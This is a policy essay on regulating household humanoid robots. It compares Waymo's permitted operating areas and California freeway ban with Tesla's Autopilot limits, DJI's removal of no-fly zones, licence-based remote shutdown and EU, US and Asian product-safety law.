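These rules protect people who neither bought the robot nor set it up. Most are easier to test than manners, because testers don't need a panel to decide whether the robot revealed where someone went. They can play the owner and try to get the robot to break each rule, perhaps by claiming to be worried about a wife who is late home. A robot that fails should not be sold anywhere. Privacy would need the most attention, because the models in *RobotValues* gave it so little weight.

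One objection is that a company in California would be imposing its values on everyone else. Liu and colleagues say that designers of humanoids must consider under whose authority a robot acts, and a maker's private rulebook is a poor answer. In July, two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative to set boundaries for humanoid robots used for emotional companionship, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). UBTech, which had more than 13,000 pre-orders for such robots, stressed in response that they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". Rules like these can be introduced quickly, but the companies that sell the robots have an interest in keeping them lenient.

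A short list of minimum requirements based on widely accepted human rights would be easier to defend than a long one. It would not cover shoes, shrines or who eats first. People from the groups it protects should help write it, including live-in domestic workers and disabled people who depend on relatives. Some governments would still object, and a maker might then have to choose between keeping the requirements and selling in those countries.

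Another objection is that absolute rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect. A woman with dementia may leave the house at two in the morning, and a robot that refused to tell her son would put her in danger. A parent needs to know if a six-year-old has gone out. The ban on reporting therefore needs exceptions, but an abusive relative will try to exploit them by claiming that a healthy adult is confused. The maker could require evidence from a doctor or a court before turning on monitoring, and have the robot tell the person they are being monitored. This would be slow for a family whose relative becomes confused overnight, so the robot might also need to send a brief emergency alert that does not start continuous tracking.

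The three approaches can work together if the robot applies them in a fixed order. It would check the floor first, then the wishes of the person affected, then the household's settings, and use the regional default only if none of these settled the matter. On the first evening with the family, it would leave the offering alone by default. If the daughter told it not to fold her clothes, it would have to work out which were hers and leave them, even if her father had asked for all the washing to be done.

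## How operating limits have been enforced on cars and could be on robots

Limits on a robot's locations and chores protect people only if the robot keeps to them after it is sold. No regulator appears to have enforced such limits on a household robot yet, but two American companies provide contrasting examples with cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, needs a California permit that specifies where its cars may drive themselves. Tesla described the proper conditions for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in the owner's manual but let drivers switch it on outside those conditions.

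### How California licenses a driverless car

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, completing 50,000 miles at each stage for an ordinary car, before it can apply to deploy its cars commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

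Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must identify its ODD and certify that it has designed its cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The company must also list the weather, road types and other conditions that the cars can't handle, and explain how the cars will react to them. Local authorities receive the ODD and a list of the roads that the cars will use. To add an area or type of road, the company needs another 25,000 test miles and a new approval. It also needs approval to remove a restriction that it proposed itself.

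The 50,000 test miles alone are too few to measure injury risk well. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car as safe as those drivers would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing the test miles without an injury crash, and a car with five times their injury crash rate would still have a 39 per cent chance. The DMV therefore also reviews a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and can restrict the permit later. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, notes that robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

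Waymo usually begins preparing for a new city by having people drive its cars manually to map the streets. It then tests with a specialist behind the wheel, and offers rides to employees before the public. In Tokyo, its first test city abroad, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began driving Waymo's cars around seven central wards in 2025. A robot maker could similarly send robots and operators into homes in Chennai months before taking orders there.

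Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes Waymo's staged expansion south from San Francisco, which began in August 2024 and reached Mountain View, about 35 miles away, in June 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV approved a far larger area that November, covering the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. A map published by the California Public Utilities Commission shows the southern part of this ODD as a shaded area. A household robot's ODD could not be drawn this way if it depended on the family's sleeping arrangements or the condition of a gas hose.

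### The freeway ban

Waymo started offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told reporters that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

Waymo paused its freeway rides the following May to improve how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct their software. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) says the recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

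On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the California DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its fixes work.

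Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel and kept offering rides on city streets. The DMV had removed one type of road from the ODD without shutting down the service, and Waymo could apply the change to every car because it controls the whole fleet.

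However, the permit had not kept the cars out of the work zones. A car can stay within a county by checking its position against a map, but it has to recognise a closed lane when it gets there. Similarly, a robot maker could keep most of its robots out of a country where they haven't been tested, but it couldn't keep them away from a sleeping person they fail to detect.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He added that Waymo needs freeways to reach airports, which account for much of the business it hopes to win. The company therefore has a strong reason to fix the software, but also a reason to declare it fixed too early. Waymo made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the November incidents followed, so it makes sense for someone else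 to judge the evidence this time.

### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than its estimate for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, the reduction is 95 per cent.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and finds that Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin.

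The Austin sample was small, and Waymo had only just begun operating there. In the company's later figures, its cars had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers, although that is a different measure. Early results from a new region can therefore make a system look safer or less safe than it is, which makes it risky to approve robots after a brief local trial.

Waymo's safety record also applies to particular kinds of road. Half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Waymo's own comparison uses human crash rates that exclude freeways, so it can't show whether its cars were safer than human drivers there.

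Nobody was hurt on Route 101 in November, but the DMV acted because it considered it dangerous in itself to repeatedly enter places where people were working. A robot regulator could likewise treat dropped pans as dangerous before anyone is scalded.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The owner's manual warned that the steering feature was meant for limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but the car let the driver use it on this road.

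In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to develop a way to verify that the carmakers had done so.

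The other five companies replied, but Tesla had not formally responded by early 2020. It had told NTSB investigators that operating limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. NHTSA had no plans to develop the verification method. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit another lorry crossing a Florida highway, again killing the Tesla's driver.

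Tesla's argument has some merit, since a supervising driver can see crossing traffic and brake. But IIHS warns that supervising such systems is monotonous, drivers' attention drifts, and many trust the technology too much. Tesla could also have used software to limit where its system worked. General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, worked only on highways the company had mapped when it was introduced in 2017.

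After reviewing 956 crashes, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with the steering feature. Tesla did not agree with the analysis but sent the cars a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the feature away from limited-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still turn the feature on where the manual advised against using it.

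In April 2024, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes before the recall in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Waymo runs taxis without drivers, while Tesla sells cars to people who must supervise them, so the companies differ in more than their limits. Their cases still show that the form of a limit can change how it is enforced. Drivers had to read Tesla's limit, remember it and choose to obey it every day, whereas Waymo's geographic limit is part of the software, and a public authority has to approve any extension.

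A company can also build limits into a product it sells. A California DMV list from March 2024 includes a deployment permit for Mercedes-Benz, which put its Drive Pilot system in customers' own cars. The system would drive the car only on approved freeways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour.

### Controls that a robot maker could use

A maker can most easily control where its robot is used by refusing orders from places where it has not tested the robot. A family in Chennai could get around this by asking a cousin in California to buy a NEO and ship it, or by buying a used one online. The maker has more control if it rents the robot out, because it still owns the robot and can demand it back. It has the most control with a service like Tau's, where technicians decide which apartments to take the robot to.

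For a robot that may change owners, the maker could tie activation to an address. The robot would arrive locked and work only with a valid licence, a digitally signed file sent by the maker's server that lists the robot's serial number, the approved home, the permitted chores and an expiry date. Changing "Chennai" to "San Francisco" in the file would invalidate the signature, though a skilled hacker might alter the software that checks it.

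The robot also has to determine where it is. Its internet connection is poor evidence, since a cheap VPN can make a connection from India appear to come from California. Satellite positioning is unreliable indoors and can't distinguish one flat from the flat above it. A match with the map from the installation assessment would be much harder to fake, because the owner would have to make the new home look like the old one. If the family moved, the rooms would no longer match the map, and the robot would lock until someone assessed the new home.

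The map would still match if the family sold the flat with the robot in it. The maker could require each new owner to register before the robot would run, but a seller could get around this by handing over the password. California requires makers of automated cars to explain how second-hand buyers will learn about the cars' limits, which would be a sensible minimum for robots. Address checks also create a danger. If a woman left a violent husband and took the robot with her, his account could show him where she had gone.

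Makers can also lock each function until they have tested it, as 1X reportedly plans to do with cooking. With a general-purpose robot, an owner may get around the lock by describing the chore differently. A robot that rejects the command "cook the rice" might still follow instructions to put a pot on the hob, turn a knob and stir. The lock therefore has to respond to what the robot sees, such as a flame or steam, and will fail whenever the robot doesn't recognise these signs.

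### Switching robots off from a distance

A maker could respond to a danger discovered after the sale by suspending the robot remotely, provided the robot first puts down anything hot it is carrying. California already requires robotaxi companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official's message. If the DMV suspends a permit for cars that customers own, the maker must notify every affected owner. It must also keep such cars from driving themselves until they have the latest safety updates.

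An owner could defeat a suspension by disconnecting the robot from the internet. Expiring licences limit how long this works. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots in homes and discovers a fault that burns someone in one chore in 1,000. If 2 per cent of the robots are offline and each does five chores a day, 30-day licences would allow up to 30,000 more chores and about 30 burns. Seven-day licences would reduce that to 7,000 chores and about seven burns. (All these figures are invented.)

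Short licences also have a drawback. If the maker's servers failed for longer than the licences lasted, every robot would stop, including those that help disabled people dress or eat. The maker could also go out of business. In December 2024 Embodied, which made an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, told owners that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. A reasonable compromise would let a disconnected robot keep folding clothes for a month but require a licence issued that day for anything involving heat, blades or lifting a person.

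### Insurers and warranties

An insurer could refuse to cover a robot outside its approved home or chores. This could be powerful if the insurer covers the maker, because one policy might determine whether thousands of robots can operate. California requires makers of automated cars to show before deployment that they can pay for deaths, injuries and damage with insurance, a bond or their own funds.

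If one robot chore in 100,000 scalded someone and each injury cost $50,000, an insurer would expect to pay about $910 a year for each robot doing five chores a day. In a region where scalds were ten times as common, it would expect to pay about $9,100, more than the $5,988 it costs to rent NEO for a year. An insurer that knew this would refuse cover or insist that the maker block cooking there. But before the robots arrive, it has no claims from that region to base its estimate on. It might charge the same price everywhere or stay out of small markets, as the maker might.

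A household insurance policy is weaker protection. An owner may never read the exclusion for cooking, and the insurer will probably discover the breach only after a claim. A guest who is scalded could then have to seek compensation from a family that has no money.

A maker can also refuse free warranty repairs to anyone who uses the robot in an unapproved country. This might discourage a buyer who has spent $20,000, but it doesn't stop the robot from working there. A warranty condition is closer to Tesla's manual than to Waymo's permit, and it protects the maker more than the people near the robot.

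### DJI removes its locks

A maker that installs a lock voluntarily can also remove it. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, began adding no-fly zones to its software more than a decade ago. After a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company quickly issued an update to stop its drones from flying over central Washington. Its software came to block flights around places such as major airports unless the pilot obtained an unlock.

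In January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. The company said that pilots are responsible for obeying the law and that American regulators did not require it to block flights. It added that drones now broadcast an identifying signal that helps the authorities find offenders. It had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. The American announcement came days after a DJI drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires.

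DJI's case for removing the locks has some merit, since they sometimes blocked pilots who had permission to fly, and a regulator may be better placed than a manufacturer to decide who can enter an airspace. But pilots who don't know the rules lost a safeguard, and identifying a pilot after a collision doesn't prevent it.

1X could likewise unblock cooking in a routine update, perhaps because a competitor's robot had started to cook. Test results might justify the change, but customers would have only the company's judgement to rely on. In California, a carmaker that wanted to drop a comparable restriction from its permit would first need the DMV's approval.

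### Why homes are harder to police than roads

Enforcement against Waymo was easier because its cars drive on public roads. Other drivers could see them, video of the incident on Interstate 280 spread widely, and the DMV acted five days later. When a household robot rolls over a sleeping mat, the only witnesses may be the family and the maker. The family may not know that the maker had excluded floor bedding from the robot's operating domain, and the maker has little reason to publicise it.

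Roads also have official names, speed limits and published maps. Once Waymo has mapped a freeway, every car in its fleet can use the map, whereas a map of one family's rooms is useful only to that family's robot. A taxi barred from freeways can still reach most destinations by other streets, but a robot in a one-room home can't work there at all if it is barred from that room.

Cars carry number plates, and California marks automated cars on their registration cards. Police there can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Household robots have no comparable register, and few people would want police to monitor robots in their homes. A regulator would have to rely much more on records from the robots. It could require makers to keep these records and have outsiders check them.

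Those records would need to include how much the robots work as well as what goes wrong. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies reported their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage. Ten burns in a year would be alarming from 100 robots that cook once a week, but much less so from 10,000 that cook every day.

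## What product safety law can require before a household robot is sold

California licenses driverless cars area by area, but no authority appears to do the same for household robots. Before a robot is sold in the European Union, the maker or an outside body shows that it meets legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The EU, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea do not appear to require tests in local homes. The EU comes closest, with a rule about the data used to develop an AI system, but the rule does not apply to products until August 2028 and may never apply to many household robots.

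### The European rule on data

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train, validate and test such a system must take into account the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which it is meant to be used. *Article 10*, as published online by the European Commission, also requires the maker to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and to examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety.

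For the Californian robot, a free-standing gas ring could count as part of the geographical setting, and a room used for both cooking and sleeping as part of the contextual setting. Eating on the floor is part of the behavioural setting. A maker that trained the robot only in Californian houses and offered it for every European home would struggle to show that its data took these settings into account.

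But the rule applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and the maker writes the intended purpose. The maker could, for example, declare that the robot is for homes with built-in hobs. The rule also concerns data rather than results, so it sets no minimum number of homes and no success rate. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, which is close to a release criterion, but the maker chooses suitable metrics and thresholds.

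Article 42(1) presumes that a system trained and tested on data reflecting its setting of use complies with Article 10(4), according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 42*. An authority that disagreed would have to show why the data were inadequate. Training data alone would not be enough. Figure could point to Index footage from many countries, but its published test took place only around San Francisco, so Figure would also need test data from Europe.

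The Act doesn't specify how closely data must reflect a setting, so thousands of hours recorded in one mock apartment in Lisbon might count as local data. Objectways has made similar studio recordings in India.

### When a household robot counts as high-risk

These rules apply only if the robot is high-risk. The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* sets two conditions for AI in products, and a robot must meet both to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

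Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, AI used solely for convenience or automation no longer counts as a safety component. This partly supports a maker who might argue that its software folds clothes for the owner's convenience and has no safety role. However, AI still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, which clearly includes a model that moves a pan of hot oil past a child.

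The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May before the Omnibus became law, apply similar reasoning to ordinary appliances. Most AI in washing machines and televisions is not a safety component because its failure would cause only inconvenience. But software that saves fuel in a household gas appliance would be a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. The Commission also counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ordinary activities, so a lasting fear of falling might qualify.

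A household robot would therefore probably meet the safety condition. Whether it meets the condition about outside assessment depends on which product law covers it.

### Machine or household appliance

One law that could apply to household robots is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions. If 1X's robots count as machinery, the regulation would cover those shipped to Europe after that date.

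The EU Machinery Regulation may not apply to household robots, because it excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. No authority appears to have decided whether a humanoid that loads the dishwasher is a household appliance. The Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive describes such appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking, which fits NEO's purpose. However, the EU harmonised the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, under the same directive, so it has treated at least some robots that help people at home as machinery. The hazards of a walking robot with arms are also closer to those of a factory robot than to those of a washing machine.

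If the robot is an appliance, its Wi-Fi connection brings it under the Radio Equipment Directive. The European Commission notes that under this directive a maker can assess safety itself, without following harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance) or involving an outside body. A robot that can drop boiling water on someone would therefore go through the same safety procedure before sale as a smart speaker. Because no outside safety assessment is required, the robot would not be high-risk, and Article 10(4) would not apply to it. Under the Omnibus, an outside assessment required solely for other reasons, such as radio interference, would not make it high-risk either.

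Which law applies could depend on how a company does business. A robot that a cleaning firm brings to people's flats is harder to describe as an appliance for domestic use. The Machinery Regulation also treats a company that builds machinery and puts it into service for its own use as a manufacturer. If Tau built its own robots and used them to clean flats in Lisbon, it might face a stricter law than a company selling similar robots to families, even though Tau's technicians would be watching.

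### Outside assessment of learned safety functions

Makers of most machinery carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The European Parliament's summary of the Regulation lists six categories that need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. They include vehicle lifts and two kinds of machine-learning product: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

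A maker whose machine falls into these categories can have the notified body examine the design, approve the company's whole quality system, or verify each machine individually. The first two options would make more sense for a factory that produces 10,000 robots a year.

The notified body has to assess the machine "in respect only of those systems" that perform safety functions. A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping the arm when a network detects a person. The vision-language-action model that chooses how to fold a shirt or put down a pan would usually not perform one, although its mistakes can injure people. The notified body would therefore have reason to check whether the robot detects a child under bedding, but not how well it places a pan on a free-standing ring.

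Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation also gives no technical definition of "self-evolving", so the term might cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also those that finish training beforehand, as most machine-learning systems do. Under the narrow reading, a company could avoid outside assessment by finishing its person detector's training before sale. Under either reading, it could also avoid assessment by relying on conventional safety devices, such as motors too weak to crush a hand. Weak motors would limit the force of a collision well, but they wouldn't help the robot detect someone asleep on the floor.

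Some requirements apply with or without a notified body. The maker must determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and design it to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. A warning like the one in Tesla's manual would probably not be enough if the maker could have built in a lock. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This is the closest the Regulation comes to an enforceable operational design domain. This rule restricts tasks and places but not conditions, so a kitchen inside the permitted space could still contain a burner that slides.

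The Regulation also makes accidents easier to investigate. Learned safety systems must be able to record data on their decisions, and the maker keeps this data for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Authorities can ask for both the data and the log.

It is weaker on updates. A "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so an update that 1X had planned from the start, such as one that unlocks cooking, would probably not qualify. If a notified body had examined the design, the manufacturer would have to tell it about changes that could affect safety, but a manufacturer that had assessed the robot itself would also judge the update.

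### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because the standards that makers need and the authorities that check them were not ready.

It also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct reach, so Articles 10(4) and 42(1) no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its section on data, and these must apply by the same date in 2028. The rule on geographical setting should therefore return through the Machinery Regulation. But the Commission still has to decide which parts are relevant to machinery, and Parliament or the Council can block its text. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 42, so makers of machinery may not have that presumption.

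The AI Act exempts some products already on the market. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the requirements apply, it may keep selling units of the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. If the new machinery rules copied this exemption, a company that delivered a single robot to Lisbon in July 2028 could sell 10,000 more without meeting the data requirement. Household robots receive software updates so often that companies and authorities would soon argue over which changes were significant.

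Member states may also now let makers test high-risk AI in machinery under real-world conditions before sale, following a plan agreed with a national authority. These tests could help with regional validation. Portugal, for example, could let a company try its robot in 100 homes in Lisbon. However, no member state has to offer such tests, and the Omnibus does not require makers to run them.

### The Californian robot in Lisbon

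Suppose the family with the gas ring lives in Lisbon and orders the robot from its Californian maker. No one has tested the robot in homes like theirs, and the table shows whether that would stop the sale.

| How the law treats the robot | Assessment before sale | Would the missing test stop the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Household appliance | By the maker | No |
| Machinery without self-evolving safety functions | By the maker | Probably not |
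| Machinery with a self-evolving person detector | By a notified body, for the detector only | Possibly, if the body asks about people under bedding |
| The same machinery from August 2028 | As above, plus the new AI requirements | Possibly, unless the maker excludes such homes |

In early 2027, then, the only likely obstacle to the sale is a notified body that considers floor bedding. The gas ring is unlikely to prevent it. The maker's risk assessment should cover the ring, since a European customer with a gas cylinder in the kitchen is foreseeable, but no outsider has to read that assessment before the robot arrives.

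The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks from consumer products that more specific EU law does not address. It allows only safe products on the market. Makers must analyse the risks and consider children, older people and people with disabilities, as well as a product's ability to learn and evolve. They must also report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. But makers carry out the analysis themselves, so for this family the Regulation would probably matter only after an accident, when authorities could order a recall.

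Portugal could not simply require its own regional validation before sale. Under the Machinery Regulation, a member state may not impede the sale of compliant machinery for reasons the Regulation already covers, so a robot assessed in Germany can be sold in Lisbon. Member states may still set rules to protect people while machinery is being installed or used, provided these don't require changes to the machine that are incompatible with the Regulation. Portugal might therefore be able to require an assessment when a robot is installed. If assessors refused most homes, though, the maker could argue that the rule effectively banned sales.

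### The United States

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household products but doesn't approve them before sale. It can write mandatory safety rules, but it generally has to rely on a voluntary standard if that would reduce the risk adequately and most companies are likely to follow it. No mandatory rule appears to cover general-purpose household robots.

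The CPSC's main powers take effect once a product is on sale. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of learning that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency can then negotiate a recall or, after a hearing, order one. If the family with the gas ring lived in Texas, they could buy the Californian robot without anyone having checked it in a home like theirs. The CPSC might hear of the problem only after someone was burned.

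Children's products are an exception. Where a children's safety rule applies, an accepted laboratory must test the product before sale. A companion robot designed mainly for children aged 12 or under could need this testing, but NEO would not, even if it were used in a home with toddlers.

UL 3300, a voluntary standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain people, including in homes. It deals with hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts. Retailers or insurers may insist on a certificate even though the law does not. A certificate would be good evidence about the safety of the battery and motors, but it would not show how often the robot succeeds in kitchens unlike those in its training data.

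### China, Japan and South Korea

In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. The framework is a plan for writing future standards, under headings such as components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Complying with it does not give a company approval to sell a robot. China requires certification before sale for a list of products that includes many ordinary appliances, but general-purpose household robots do not appear to have their own entry on it.

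Japan helped lead the work on the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and adopted it as a national standard. Its electrical safety law covers parts such as chargers, and makers and importers must report serious accidents with consumer products within 10 days. In South Korea, the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in listed fields, which include health care, transport and hiring but not housework. The guidelines that South Korean officials are drafting for humanoids may fill this gap, especially if the state makes them a condition for the 1,700 robots it plans to buy.

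None of the three countries appears to legally require a maker to test a household robot in local homes before selling it.

### What the standards cover

Where the law leaves the assessment to the maker, standards largely determine what the maker checks. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour. The maker works through a list of hazards, including battery charging, instability, navigation errors and incorrect autonomous decisions, and reduces each risk to an acceptable level.

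A conscientious maker could find the sliding gas ring this way. But the standard contains no instruction to sample homes in each region, measure success in the worst-served group or compare the training data with future customers' homes. It predates vision-language-action models. The revised edition extends to service robots in general, though Lee's complaint about the committees applies to it too.

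A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, a problem that older standards largely avoided. The title of ISO 25785-1, the standard in preparation for robots that must keep their balance, restricts it to industrial robots. Factories and warehouses are the first large customers for such robots, so the committee can assume trained staff and no children. The standard's methods for measuring balance could be useful for NEO, but a certificate based on trained staff would not be.

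A study group at IEEE, the international engineers' association, reviewed the gaps in humanoid standards and recommended work on classification, stability, and interaction between people and humanoids. Classification would make it possible to specify which robots a rule covers. The stability work would include ways to measure how close a robot is to falling. Regional testing is not one of the three areas, although anyone who tests interaction has to decide which people to recruit.

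### Options for reform

The simplest reform would require every maker to publish an operational design domain for each chore. EU machinery law already requires makers to define their machines' limits, so much of the work would be writing these down in a common format. Makers could then list so many exclusions that they could blame the owner for almost any accident. A regulator could discourage this by requiring each maker to estimate the share of homes that its limits exclude. It could also treat common conditions as foreseeable even when the maker has excluded them. If a third of a country's kitchens had free-standing cooking rings, for example, excluding them in the manual would not be enough, and the robot would have to recognise a ring and refuse to cook.

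Requiring a regional test report would go further. Critics can point out that nobody has shown that a home's location predicts failure, while the testing would certainly add expense. Under the earlier plan of 299 ten-minute trials in each of 20 groups of homes, 20 robots working eight hours a day would need about six days to complete the trials for one country. Repeating them in all 27 EU countries would take about 24 weeks, and finding the homes would take longer. Pooling samples among countries with similar housing would avoid much of this testing. The law could also require reports only for a maker's first few markets and drop the requirement if results barely differed between them. Those reports would provide the missing evidence, though the first makers would pay for testing that also benefited later competitors.

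Labels are cheaper, and EU law already requires paper safety information for machinery that ordinary consumers may use. But buyers may read "tested in Portugal" as "safe in my flat". A better label would give results for different conditions. For example, the invented robot's label could give separate success rates for built-in hobs and free-standing rings, and state that nobody has tested the robot around floor bedding. Few buyers would study a long table, but a reviewer or a consumer group would, and a maker might improve the robot's performance on rings to avoid printing a low rate.

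The EU could introduce outside audits without passing a new law. The Machinery Regulation lets the Commission add a category of machinery to the list of those that an outside auditor, called a notified body, must assess. The category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Household robots could plausibly qualify. The Commission would first have to make clear that they are machinery, because listing them would otherwise have no effect. It must also consider accident data covering at least the previous four years, which don't exist for these robots. Member states' next regular reports are due only in July 2030, but the Commission may use other information, and any member state with concerns can make it assess a category immediately.

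Makers would object that an auditor can't keep up with software that changes every few weeks. If a notified body had to approve every update, urgent safety fixes would be late. It could instead approve the company's procedure for testing updates and inspect a sample of them, requiring advance approval only for updates that let the robot do a new chore. The maker would still be paying its own auditor, although the Regulation forbids notified bodies from tying their assessors' pay to the results. A hypothetical €300,000 audit would add €30 to the price of each robot if the company sold 10,000, but €1,500 if it sold 200, so a small company might need a reduced fee.

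Mandatory incident reporting would cost less than audits and would reveal dangers that no test before sale can find, but it would come too late to protect the first person hurt. It could also make the most honest company look the worst, unless makers had to report how much their robots work. Reports would need to record the kind of home, or a cluster of accidents on gas rings would be hard to see in the total.

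This may be the easiest of the five reforms to achieve in Europe, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is among the provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery by August 2028. That duty covers events such as deaths and serious harm to health, so it probably would not cover a pan that slid off a cooker ring and hurt nobody. The Commission would have to add near misses if it wanted to learn of such hazards before someone was burned.
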